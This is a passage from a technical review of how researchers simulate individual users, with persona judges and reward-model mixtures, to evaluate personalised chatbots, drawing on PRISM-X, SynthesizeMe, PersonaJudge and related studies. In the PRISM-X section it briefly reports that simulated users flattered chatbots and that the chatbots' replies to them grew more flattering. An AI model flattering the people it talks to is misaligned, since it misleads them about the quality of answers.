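Apart from the election results, all these comparisons with human answers use polls. PRISM-X comes closer to preference data, because its simulated participants recovered real people's overall ranking of chatbots. But a simulation can match a population's totals without matching its members, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*. They trained a simulator on prediction-market prices, which reflect the beliefs of many traders, and then tested it on individual people's responses.

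## Does one simulated user choose what the real person would choose?

Researchers can test a persona judge by giving it a real person's profile, showing it responses that the person has rated, and counting how often it agrees with the person. They can't test PersonalLLM's simulated users this way, because those users are reward-model mixtures with random weights and don't correspond to real people. A mixture represents a real person only after researchers fit its weights to that person's choices.

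So far, neither reward-model mixtures nor written personas have predicted individual choices well. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated real participants and identified their favourite of four chatbots in at most 40% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fitted mixtures have sometimes beaten prompted judges on the same people, but a reward model given no information about the individual can do as well or better.

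### Volunteers playing invented people

Castricato and colleagues compared language models with people playing the same personas. They gave each of 80 participants one of 20 invented personas, described by traits such as core values and taste in entertainment. Four participants played each persona, and each answered ten questions as the persona would. The researchers took the majority answer from three of the four and compared it with the answers of GPT-4 and three other models.

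They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4, which they call substantial agreement. But with ten questions per persona, a single answer can move kappa from 0.6 to 0.8. If the model and the participants each pick the first option half the time, kappa is 0.6 when they agree on eight questions and 0.8 when they agree on nine.

The paper is also inconsistent about which model did best. It singles out GPT-4 for its high agreement with the participants, then reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with them more. A figure caption describes GPT-4's accuracy as relatively low.

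The participants were playing roles and never stated their own preferences, whichever model did best. When a young volunteer and GPT-4 both play a retired manager, they rely on common assumptions about retired managers. A high kappa shows that they share those assumptions, but no real retired manager checked whether their choices were right. The TutorDuel comparison with human readers has the same limit.

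### Real people and their doubles

PRISM-X avoids this problem because every simulated user represents a real participant. The 530 returning participants completed up to four trials, one each on their values, a controversial topic, their emotional wellbeing and a topic of their choice. In each trial, they typed an opening message and saw replies from four chatbots. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes and ranked them, without knowing which was which.

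All four chatbots were versions of Meta's Llama. One was the standard model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had trained a third on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a fourth on the same ratings with a short set of numbers learned for each participant. Overall, the participants liked the individually trained chatbot best, closely followed by the pooled one, then the standard one and then the prompted one.

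GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the participant's demographics, their own description of how an AI should behave, and a statement of their personal values, all from 2023. When participants reread what they had written about AI behaviour, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, so outdated profiles probably explain few of GPT-4o's errors.

The researchers ran the simulation in two ways. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the harder one, it received only the participant's profile and the trial's instructions, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and then ranked them. The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

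GPT-4o recovered the overall popularity of the chatbots almost perfectly. Its popularity scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when it read the participants' conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. There were only four chatbots, but two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at 0.98 or more only about 1% of the time. GPT-4o made one ranking error, in the easier version, where it put the pooled chatbot ahead of the individually trained one.

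It did much worse on individuals. The table compares its rankings with each participant's own. The second and third rows are estimated from the chatbots' popularity, without simulated users.

| Source of the predicted ranking | Average Kendall's tau | Favourite found |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| Another participant's ranking, picked at random | about 0.06 | about 27% |
| The same overall ranking for everyone | about 0.22 | about 33% |
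| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The estimates are based on how often participants ranked each chatbot first. Compared with the standard chatbot, the odds were about 1.7 for the individually trained one, 1.6 for the pooled one and 0.8 for the prompted one. Including the standard chatbot's 1, these add up to 5.1, so the individually trained chatbot was the favourite in about 1.7/5.1, or 33%, of trials. If full rankings follow the same odds, a participant would put two chatbots in the same order as the overall ranking 61% of the time, on average across pairs. That gives a tau of 0.61 − 0.39, or 0.22.

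GPT-4o's rankings contained some information about the particular trial, because they matched the participant better than another participant's ranking would have. But ignoring the profiles and predicting the overall ranking for everyone would have equalled GPT-4o's tau in the easier version and doubled it in the harder one. GPT-4o clearly beat this simple rule only in finding favourites from the participant's own conversations.

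Even that advantage may not come from the profile. The conversations contain the participant's own messages, and someone who complains to one chatbot and thanks another has already revealed a preference. A researcher could measure the profile's contribution by swapping profiles between participants and having GPT-4o rank the same conversations again.

The participants' own consistency, 0.57, is a useful comparison, but a simulated user could score higher. If the participants' ratings and rankings were equally noisy measures of one true order, a simulated user that reproduced that order exactly would score about √0.57, or 0.75. GPT-4o's 0.22 looks even weaker against that figure.

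### The conversations they had

When GPT-4o played different participants, its conversations were far more alike than the participants' own. Kirk and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning any two users' messages were. For every kind of trial, these distances were so much smaller between simulated users than between people that the two distributions barely overlapped. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

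The simulated users tended to pick familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. GPT-4o may avoid these topics because of its safety training. People also discussed recent events, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

However, differences in topic don't seem to explain why GPT-4o predicted individuals so badly. In an additional test, the researchers gave it the participant's real opening message and let it continue the conversation. The results were similar to those from conversations it had started itself.

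GPT-4o also did not write like the people it was simulating. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the naturalness of people's messages at 7.3 on average and the simulated ones at 2.3. The simulated users flattered the chatbots more (3.4 against 1.2) and more often repeated phrases from their profiles (3.6 against 1.4).

This made the chatbots' answers to simulated users more flattering, more specific and more opinionated than their answers to people. In the harder version of the test, GPT-4o therefore ranked different responses from the ones the participant had ranked.

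The difference could also grow during a conversation. When a person's message was unusually agreeable, the chatbot's next reply tended to be more agreeable too, and the reverse was also true. But when a simulated user became more agreeable, the chatbot's next reply tended to become less agreeable. A simulated user that ranks a fixed set of responses avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer that design when people have already rated the responses.

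GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe giving it a profile as a common but relatively naive method. A newer model might do better, though it would still have to guess whatever the profile leaves out.

### Learning from earlier choices

A person's earlier choices can show tastes that a profile leaves out. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turns such choices into a prompt. A language model first predicts which response the person chose in some earlier pairs and explains why. The program discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction, then keeps the set that best helps the model predict the person's other choices. The model writes a persona from these explanations, and the program selects the most useful earlier choices to include as examples in the prompt.

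The test of the method covered PRISM participants and Chatbot Arena users. It was deliberately hard because it included only users' pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. For most people, the method had only 5 to 15 earlier pairs to learn from.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, examples of a person's choices improved predictions, but a written persona did not. On PRISM, the judge correctly predicted 54.4% of choices with no information about the person, 53.9% with demographics, 53.8% with the written persona and 57.8% with the examples. On Chatbot Arena, the examples raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, while the persona alone lowered it to 53.7%. Personas did help a smaller Llama model on Chatbot Arena.

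The personas may have been too generic. A description such as "values clear and balanced answers" would fit nearly anyone. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare each PRISM participant's persona with what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. It rated 56% of the personas written by the 70B model as a strong match, but also 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random participant.

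More capable judges didn't predict PRISM choices much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5% without personal information and 57.8% with the full method. Adding examples may help more than using a better judge. On Chatbot Arena, each additional earlier choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, in a test with up to 15 choices.

### Asking people to explain themselves

A person's earlier choice doesn't show why they made it. Someone who chose the Naples answer may love pizza, or may have found the Colosseum answer too long. *PERSONAJUDGE* collected reasons as well as choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose "neutral". They then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud.

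The language model received up to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall when given eight judgments and the annotator's spoken reasons. It correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness judgments and 55.8% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples. Adding records of clicks and reading time usually made the predictions worse. The spoken reasons helped more, but collecting them took about five times as long per item.

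Some of the gain came from learning the individual annotator's preferences. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with examples from the annotator being simulated than with examples from other annotators. A simulation that had learned only how to do the task would have done equally well with anyone's examples.

But always predicting an annotator's most common answer, such as "neutral", worked about as well. The language model scored 1.9 points lower than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. So much of what a model learns from a few examples could be a person's habit of choosing "neutral" rather than their taste for particular answers.

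Personalisation matters most when someone disagrees with the consensus. Annotators did so on 20% to 23% of items, and the simulation gave the annotator's actual answer on 36% to 37% of these. That is only slightly better than picking one of the three answers at random, which would be right 33% of the time, though the researchers point out that a prediction based on the consensus would always be wrong on these items.

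The simulation was also less accurate for annotators who disagreed with the others more often. The correlation between an annotator's disagreement rate and prediction accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. A chatbot developer has the most to gain from simulating such people, because a standard chatbot already suits everyone else.

### Newer judges and human ratings

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) suggests that the question remains open even with newer models. Zhang et al. extracted facts about 47 real users from old chatbot conversations. Three annotators and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared generic responses with ones personalised using these facts.

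The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, and small reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. For comparison, the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If the 0.37 was measured against the average of the three annotators, a fourth annotator would probably reach about 0.44, so the best judge would be only a little worse than another person.

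The annotators read other people's conversations and guessed what those users would like. The study therefore measures how well language models agree with outside readers, as PERSONA's human study did. It doesn't show whether the users themselves would have agreed with the models or the annotators.

A study by Zhang and colleagues suggests why a profile can mislead a persona judge. When asked which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given question, each annotator picked about 20% of them, while the language models picked 40% to 60%. Before further training, one small model selected the user's creativity as a fact that should affect the answer to a simple factual question. Some judges also gave higher ratings to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, though such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators.

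A persona judge with this tendency would pick the travel answer that begins "As a retired history teacher, you'll love...", even if the real teacher only wanted to know where to eat. The choice would seem specific to the teacher but would come from a general preference for answers that mention the profile.

### Fitting a mixture to a person

To make a reward-model mixture that represents a real person, a researcher starts with the person's choices and works back to the weights. Let d_b be the amount by which base reward model b scores response A above response B. If the person puts weight w_b on that model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

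P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_b w_b · d_b))

The researcher uses ordinary logistic regression to find the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. The base scores stay fixed, so fitting the weights doesn't require retraining a language model.

Suppose one base model rewards advice about food and another rewards advice about history. We show someone ten pairs of answers, and in each pair the food answer scores 2 points higher on the first model and 2 points lower on the second. With weight w on the first model and 1 − w on the second, the food answer leads by 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2 points in each pair.

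If the person chooses food in eight of the ten pairs, the best weight, w, predicts food 80% of the time. That requires a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so w is about 0.85. One fewer food choice would lower w by 0.14, to about 0.71, and the standard error with eight food choices is about 0.2. Ten choices therefore show that this person leans towards food, but not precisely how much.

PersonalLLM's mixtures have nine free weights, so ten choices would provide barely one choice per weight. Possible remedies include using fewer base scoring functions or adding a penalty that discourages large weights unless the choices clearly support them. Asking more informative questions would also help, since ten pairs that all set food against history would not show whether the person likes jokes.

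In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a program chooses each question in light of the person's earlier answers. It keeps a record of what those answers have revealed:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

Here d is the list of score gaps for a pair the person has already judged, p is the predicted chance of choosing the first response, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, which is when the person's answer is hardest to predict. The program looks for a new pair with a large value of dᵀH⁻¹d, meaning that the two responses differ in a way that earlier questions haven't tested. It then generates two responses that differ in that way.

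The method also learns its own base scoring functions instead of borrowing existing reward models, so it needs a dataset that records which person made each choice. Its weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. Larger weights make the predictions more decisive, so the model can represent people who are more consistent than others. On simulated users, five choices were enough for it to predict preferences better than a standard reward model.

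### Do the base functions need to know about people?

Barreto and colleagues used nearly the same kind of model and tested whether the learned scoring functions matter. Their simulated users each liked or disliked each of 13 simple features of a text. After ten choices from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. They also fitted weights to the internal features of a reward model trained without a record of who made which choice. This did no better than making no adjustment for the user.

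This could be a problem when fitting PersonalLLM's ten reward models to real people, because those models also learned from pooled choices and may not separate the qualities on which people differ. The problem may be less severe with ten models than with the features of a single model, because the ten at least disagree with each other.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how well such a model can generalise to new people. More choices from the same group of people reduce the error only up to a point, because the group might not include anyone with the new person's tastes. Adding more people can reduce it further. Their formula implies that, for a fixed number of choices, it is better to collect one from each of many people than many from each of a few.

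In the same test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o read ten of the user's choices and did no better than chance. But these users chose by rules that could include a dislike of adverbs or of synonyms for words in the question. A language model's knowledge of people helps little in guessing such rules but should help more with real people, so the result doesn't show that fitted weights are generally better than prompted judges.

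A reward model can fail when it has too many parameters to learn from one person's limited data. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) adapted a separate reward model to each person's past writing instead of fitting a few weights. On product reviews, the model gave nearly the same score to everything for a quarter of the people. Zhang and He measured success by word overlap with what each person had written, not by the person's choices.

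*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also tested its method with real people. After about ten answers from each user, the study used the fitted weights to steer GPT-4o's responses. It reports that users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

The 67% win rate is encouraging for personalisation, but it doesn't show how often the fitted user would make the same choice as the person. The steered responses could also have won because they were better in ways everyone likes. A researcher could check this by showing people responses steered by someone else's weights. If those won as often, the fitted weights would have captured only a general preference.

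### Both methods on the same people

Two studies have tested fitted mixtures and prompted judges on the choices of PRISM participants. The SynthesizeMe study included PAL, which gives each person weights over a small set of typical preferences. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, by Zhao and colleagues, tested the Meta Reward Model (MRM), which mixes two scoring functions and adjusts their weights using the person's choices in other conversations. The two weights sum to one, so a single number distinguishes one participant from another.

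The table shows how often each method predicted which of two responses a participant had rated higher. The first column is from the SynthesizeMe study, which used Llama 3.1 8B throughout. The second is from Zhao and colleagues, whose prompted judge was a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hard PRISM pairs | PRISM pairs rated more than 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without personal information | 52.8% | not tested |
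| Judge with demographics or a profile | 54.1% | 62.4% |
| Judge with information from past choices | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Mixture fitted to the person | 54.2% (PAL) | 69.1% (MRM) |
| Reward model without personal information | 64.3% | 64.7% |

The columns can't be compared, because the first contains only pairs on which several judges had disagreed. Within each column, though, the reward model without personal information beat every prompted judge. In the first study, it also beat the fitted mixture by ten points. That reward model had the advantage of training on choices from many PRISM participants, including people who had made too few choices for the personalised methods to use.

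MRM's lead in the second column is harder to interpret. It beat the prompted judge given past choices by 5.5 points, but unlike the judge, it had trained on PRISM, and it was built on a larger model. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two results aren't directly comparable. They tested the methods on all of PRISM's rated turns, so if MRM's training included some of those turns, its 69.1% is too high.

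MRM beat the reward model without personal information by 4.4 points. That model hadn't trained on PRISM, so part of MRM's advantage probably comes from learning what PRISM participants like in general. Another reward model that trained on PRISM but doesn't use a mixture scored 69.5%. A researcher could isolate the benefit of fitting the weights to each participant by giving everyone the same starting weights in MRM and measuring how far its accuracy fell.

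The two methods were closer on Community Alignment, another collection of real people's choices. MRM identified a person's favourite among up to four responses 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the judge that saw past choices, 41.8% for the reward model without personal information, and 38.9% for the judge with only a profile. Seeing past choices therefore raised the prompted judge's accuracy by four percentage points, much more than on PRISM.

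Prompted judges did better when people had described their views on the exact question. In OvertonBench, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a chatbot's answer represented their opinion on a political topic. The prompted judge saw what the participant had written about that topic and some of their other ratings. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.54, compared with 0.34 for MRM and 0.09 for the reward model without personal information.

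We would expect this from how the two methods work. A fitted mixture learns a person's general preferences from past choices and applies them to every question, so it has no obvious way to use a sentence explaining that person's view on immigration. A language model can read the sentence and compare it with the answer. But people rarely write down their opinion on a question before asking a chatbot about it, and a profile written for general use seldom contains anything so relevant.

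## How much can a researcher control in each?

To control a simulated user, a researcher must be able to set a preference, know what the user prefers, repeat a result, and change one preference without changing the others. With a reward-model mixture, the researcher knows the weights exactly and gets highly repeatable results, but cannot directly ask for a nurse or for someone who likes short answers. With a persona judge, the researcher can ask for either in plain English, but then has to measure how the description affected the judge's preferences. Neither method lets the researcher reliably change one preference without changing others. Users defined by a few named qualities are better for this, though they resemble real people less.

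### Setting a preference

In a mixture, a researcher can choose α to set how much a population varies, or enter any weight vector directly. But the weights apply to reward models, and no reward model corresponds to a single taste or occupation. Barreto and colleagues tested both feature-based users and reward models acting as users, and they say they controlled who the users were only with the feature-based ones.

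A researcher can partly get around this by selecting users. After drawing 1,000 mixtures, the researcher could use Zollo and colleagues' regressions to estimate what each user likes, and keep the users who tend to prefer short responses. But these users would probably share other tastes too. If one base model rewards both short and formal responses, many of the selected users will put most of their weight on it and like formality as well.

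A researcher can change a persona judge by editing its profile, for example by adding "is a nurse". Castricato and colleagues tested how much such additions change the judge's choices. For each attribute in PERSONA, they built 40 short personas from three other attributes, then added the attribute to a copy of each. They compared the two versions' choices on 20 questions using Cohen's kappa, where a lower value means the attribute changed more choices. They conclude that the persona as a whole steers the choices and that no single attribute dominates.

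This test measures an attribute's effect only roughly. With 20 questions, one changed answer can move a persona's kappa by about 0.1. The comparison also lacked a second run of the unchanged personas, which would have shown how many answers change by chance.

The tested personas had three or four attributes, while a full PERSONA profile has 33 fields, so an attribute that matters in the test may have little effect in a full profile. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that the range of personas narrowed as researchers added attributes, although many researchers expect more detail to make personas more specific.

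### Knowing what a user prefers

With a mixture's weights and the stored scores, a researcher can compute every choice the simulated user will make and how many points separate the options. The researcher can then test a personalised chatbot precisely by calculating how far each response it selects falls short of the user's favourite. A single verdict from a persona judge shows only which response won.

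The weights still don't explain the mixture's choices. *reWordBench* tests reward models on texts reworded in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Leading reward models became much less accurate on these texts, sometimes doing worse than guessing. A mixture that prefers the Naples answer might therefore switch to the Colosseum answer after a rewording that wouldn't matter to any traveller. The stored scores apply only to the exact texts in the table.

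An invented persona has no true preference apart from the judge's verdicts, which depend on the judge. Dai, Feng and You (2025), in *PersonalizedRouter*, used this dependence to create more users for a test of chatbot routers. They had three language models play each of 200 profiles under two sets of instructions and counted each combination as a separate user, for a total of 1,200. If the judges mostly agreed, many of these users would be near-duplicates, but if they often disagreed, a researcher couldn't tell from the profile alone what the user wants.

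### Repeating a result

Two researchers who use PersonalLLM's stored scores and the same weights will get the same choices. If they score new responses, they also need to match the reward models' settings, such as the number of texts scored at a time. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, reports results for the cost model that is one of PersonalLLM's ten base models. It agreed with the labels in a test set 42.9% of the time when it scored one text at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

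Batch size, the number of texts a model processes together, shouldn't affect the scores, but it did, partly because the texts were in the wrong format for the model. With the right format and better settings, agreement stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20. But Interconnects describes an error of 1% to 3% as unavoidable on most such results.

A worse fault affected a model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Given five copies of the same text in one batch, it produced scores from −1.98 to −2.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large gives the higher-scoring copy a 68% chance of being preferred to the lower-scoring one. PersonalLLM includes a DeBERTa reward model, so it matters that Zollo and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and checked that their scores were reproducible.

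Small errors in scores change a choice only when two responses are nearly tied. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested text classifiers and found that changing the batch size rarely changed the predicted category but often shifted the underlying probabilities slightly. PersonalLLM's eight responses are all meant to be good, so near-ties may be fairly common among them.

A persona judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. *s1* (2025), a study of models that reason at length, found that results could change with batch size even when the model always took the most likely next word. Some pairs of outputs matched for thousands of words, then differed in one and ended with different answers. A judge that replies only "First" or "Second" has fewer words in which to diverge.

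A researcher who runs the judge on their own hardware can largely ensure that the same prompt gets the same output. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that returned identical text for all 32 test prompts on each of three models, whether it ran the prompts alone or in a batch of 32. With a hosted model, the company controls the hardware and can change or withdraw the model. Researchers can use PERSONA's original judge only while OpenAI offers the same version of GPT-4.

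### The order of the answers

A judge's rankings can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on something unrelated to the user, such as the order of the options. In PRISM-X, where GPT-4o simulated real participants, Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of the four chatbots, so the chatbot in each position should have been ranked best about 25% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. When it read the participants' conversations instead, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. For the participants, the figure was between 23% and 29% for every position.

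This position bias is large compared with the differences the experiment was meant to measure. In GPT-4o's own conversations, a chatbot's odds of being ranked best were about six times as high in the first position as in the last. Among the participants, the odds for the most popular chatbot were only about twice those for the least popular. The simulation still recovered the overall ranking because each chatbot appeared in each position about equally often. But each simulated participant saw the chatbots in only one order per trial, so randomising the order couldn't remove the bias from individual rankings.

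The researcher can show the judge a pair of responses in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge prefers the Naples response by 0.5 in log-odds, but whichever response comes first gains 1.5. The judge will choose Naples 88% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average, 57.5%, correctly favours Naples but understates the preference, which would give 62% without the order effect. Converting each percentage to log-odds before averaging recovers the 0.5.

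Repeating the question in the same order reduces random noise but doesn't remove position bias. The TutorDuel judge's 16 runs per comparison give a probability with a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, if the runs are independent. That is precise enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

These precautions add to the cost. PersonalLLM's database of 10,000 users contains 500,000 records, each with a user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses. Finding both takes at least ten comparisons, or 20 calls to a persona judge if each pair is judged in both orders, so a persona version would need 10 million calls. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 price of six dollars per 1,000 comparisons, those calls would cost $60,000. Prices have fallen since then, but the number of calls grows with every added user. The mixtures needed 832,160 reward-model scores, which can be reused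 for any number of users.

A mixture that always picks the option with the higher score is perfectly consistent, unlike real people, whose consistency Dong and colleagues put at probably no more than 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A researcher can make the mixture less consistent by drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead. Dividing all the scores by a larger number makes the choices more random, and saving the random draws keeps the experiment repeatable.

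### Changing one thing at a time

Changing one sentence in a profile can change more than the trait it describes, because a language model fills in whatever the profile leaves out, and the new sentence can affect what it fills in. In an experiment on people, random assignment avoids this problem by keeping the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) notes that changing only a user's stated attitude to risk can also change which colour of phone case the model picks. The model may have followed the instruction about risk correctly, but the researcher can't attribute a difference in phone cases to risk alone.

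Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, simulated shoppers and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 products. They found that changing the treatment also changed things the prompt left unspecified, sometimes with implausible results. For instance, a higher price might lead a model to simulate a better shop or a richer customer.

Gui and Toubia warn that trying to fix this by specifying everything else in the prompt makes those details artificially prominent. If a profile mentions the user's income, diet and taste in phone cases, the judge may use all three, even if a real person would think about none of them. They propose telling the model about the experiment's design instead, including what varies and what stays the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) presents methods for detecting these unwanted changes and adjusting the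 results for them.

With a mixture, a researcher can see exactly which weights have changed. But the weights must sum to one, so raising one means lowering at least one other. Each reward model also responds to many qualities at once, so even a small change in the weights can alter several of the simulated user's tastes.

### Users defined by named qualities

Some researchers avoid this by building users directly from the qualities they want to study. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the source of the P-SOUPS dataset, gives each user one preference from each of three opposed pairs, worded roughly as follows.

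| Quality | One preference | The opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for an elementary school student | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

The three choices give eight possible users. To make training data, a language model wrote responses to suit a given preference, and GPT-4 chose the better match. To evaluate chatbots for a user with all three preferences, Jang and colleagues judged each quality separately. A response gained a point for each quality it won, lost a point for each it lost and got nothing for a tie. The response with a positive total won.

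Each preference has a plain meaning, unlike a weight on RM-Gemma-7B. It is also less ambiguous than an occupation, because it describes the response itself. But GPT-4 still has to interpret words such as "concise" and "friendly", so the labels contain its errors and biases.

The users are less realistic because few people want unfriendly answers, and someone who wants expert detail about their own field may want simple advice about a boiler. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that people may not stick to predefined preferences and may change their minds over time.

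A researcher can also rate each response on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and give each user a weight for each quality. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another scores 4 and 5. A user who puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on honesty scores them 4.4 and 4.3 and chooses the first. At 60% and 40%, the scores become 4.2 and 4.4, so the user chooses the second, and the researcher can explain both choices in words.

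The formula is the same as for a reward-model mixture, except that ratings of named qualities replace the base reward models. What the weights mean depends on whether the raters can judge those qualities separately. If they rate a response they like highly on every quality, the ratings will rise and fall together, and changing the weights will hardly affect the choices.

Dai and colleagues also built users from two measured quantities, performance and cost. They put both on a common scale and computed a user's score as one weight times performance minus another times cost. Nine pairs of weights produced users ranging from those who wanted the best answer at any price to those who cared mostly about saving money. These weights are easy to interpret, but they don't capture differences in taste between people with the same budget.

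### "Make this user care more about brevity, and nothing else"

This request is a useful test of all three designs. A design passes if its simulated user chooses shorter answers more often but makes the same choices as before between answers of equal length.

With a reward-model mixture, the researcher first has to find out how length and other qualities affect each base model's score. Suppose three base models score responses on a common scale. Cutting 100 words raises the first model's score by 0.5, doesn't affect the second's and lowers the third's by 0.5. Making a response more formal without changing its length raises the first model's score by 0.4, lowers the second's by 0.2 and doesn't affect the third's. The table shows two ways to change the user's weights.

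| User | Weights on the three models | Gain from cutting 100 words | Gain from formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Weight moved from the third model to the first | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weights chosen to keep formality fixed | 0.43, 0.53, 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Both changes give the user the same taste for brevity, but the first also doubles the taste for formality. The second avoids this by giving more weight to the model that dislikes formality. PersonalLLM uses ten models, which leaves nine free weights. By adjusting them, a researcher could at best change the taste for brevity while holding the tastes for eight other measured qualities fixed. The taste for any quality the researcher hasn't measured could still change. If nearly all of a user's weight is on one model, the other weights are already close to zero, so the researcher may not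 be able to lower them enough.

With a persona judge, the researcher can add "She prefers short answers" to the retired history teacher's profile. This is easy, but the researcher doesn't know how strongly the sentence will affect the judge's choices. The judge may also already favor long answers, a bias the sentence would have to overcome. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a chatbot's side of the conversation raised its odds of being ranked best by about 15%, and people and their simulated counterparts showed similar length biases.

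The researcher then runs both versions of the profile on the same pairs, in both orders. Suppose the teacher now picks the shorter answer 70% of the time, up from 40%, as intended. But on pairs of equal length, she also picks the more formal answer 62% of the time, up from 50%, perhaps because the judge now simulates a brisker person. To detect a 12-point change reliably, the researcher would need about 260 independent verdicts from each version. If the side effect is real, the researcher could follow Gui and Toubia and tell the judge that the two versions differ only in their taste for length. Their evidence comes from shopping, so the researcher would still have to repeat the check.

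P-SOUPS defines a user by named qualities, so a researcher can change one preference by replacing "very informative" with "concise". GPT-4 judges expertise and style separately, so those verdicts stay the same. But the replacement also removes the user's wish for background information, even though someone can want an answer that is both short and complete. Replacing a quality also can't make a user who already prefers concise answers care more about brevity. The researcher would have to count the brevity verdict more than once. A response that wins on brevity but loses on expertise and style has a total of −1. Counting brevity twice raises the total to 0, and counting it three times raises it to +1, so the response wins.

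Barreto and colleagues' feature-based users fit the request better because length is one of their 13 features, so the researcher can increase a user's dislike of length and leave the other 12 settings alone. But these users have no tastes beyond those features, and would judge two answers about Italy without regard to whether each discussed pizza or ruins.

A researcher could combine this precision with a mixture's broader tastes by subtracting a length penalty from the mixture's total score. For example, the equal-weights user preferred the Naples answer by 0.33 points. If the Colosseum answer were 100 words shorter, a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words would make the user prefer it by 0.17 points. The researcher can set the penalty to any strength and easily compute word counts from PersonalLLM's stored responses. When two answers are the same length, the penalties cancel and the user's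 choice stays the same.

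## Do results on simulated users carry over to real users?

When researchers have tested personalisation methods on both simulated and real users, the method that did best with simulated users has usually done best with real users too. The order of the other methods often changed, and personalisation usually helped real users less than simulated ones. Researchers have also trained a chatbot on simulated preferences. People preferred its answers to an ordinary chatbot's about 68% of the time, but the researchers didn't test how much of that lead came from personalisation.

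### One winner, different runners-up

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with four alternatives on PersonalLLM's simulated users and on real choices from 1,286 PRISM participants and from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. On each of the three datasets, they trained the methods on half of the users. They then gave each method a few choices from every user in the other half (nine on PersonalLLM, about four on PRISM, and 50 on Reddit) and had it predict other choices by the same user.

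One alternative was an existing reward model with no further training, and another was a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices. VPL summarises a user's choices as a list of hidden numbers, which its reward model uses. PAL is the fitted mixture from the SynthesizeMe study. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over the two halves. The last two columns differ in how many of each rater's choices the methods were trained on.

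| Method | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 77.3 | 83.2 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Shared reward model | 86.4 | 93.2 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 92.4 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| PAL | 85.7 | 91.7 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| LoRe | 93.8 | 96.0 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.5 |

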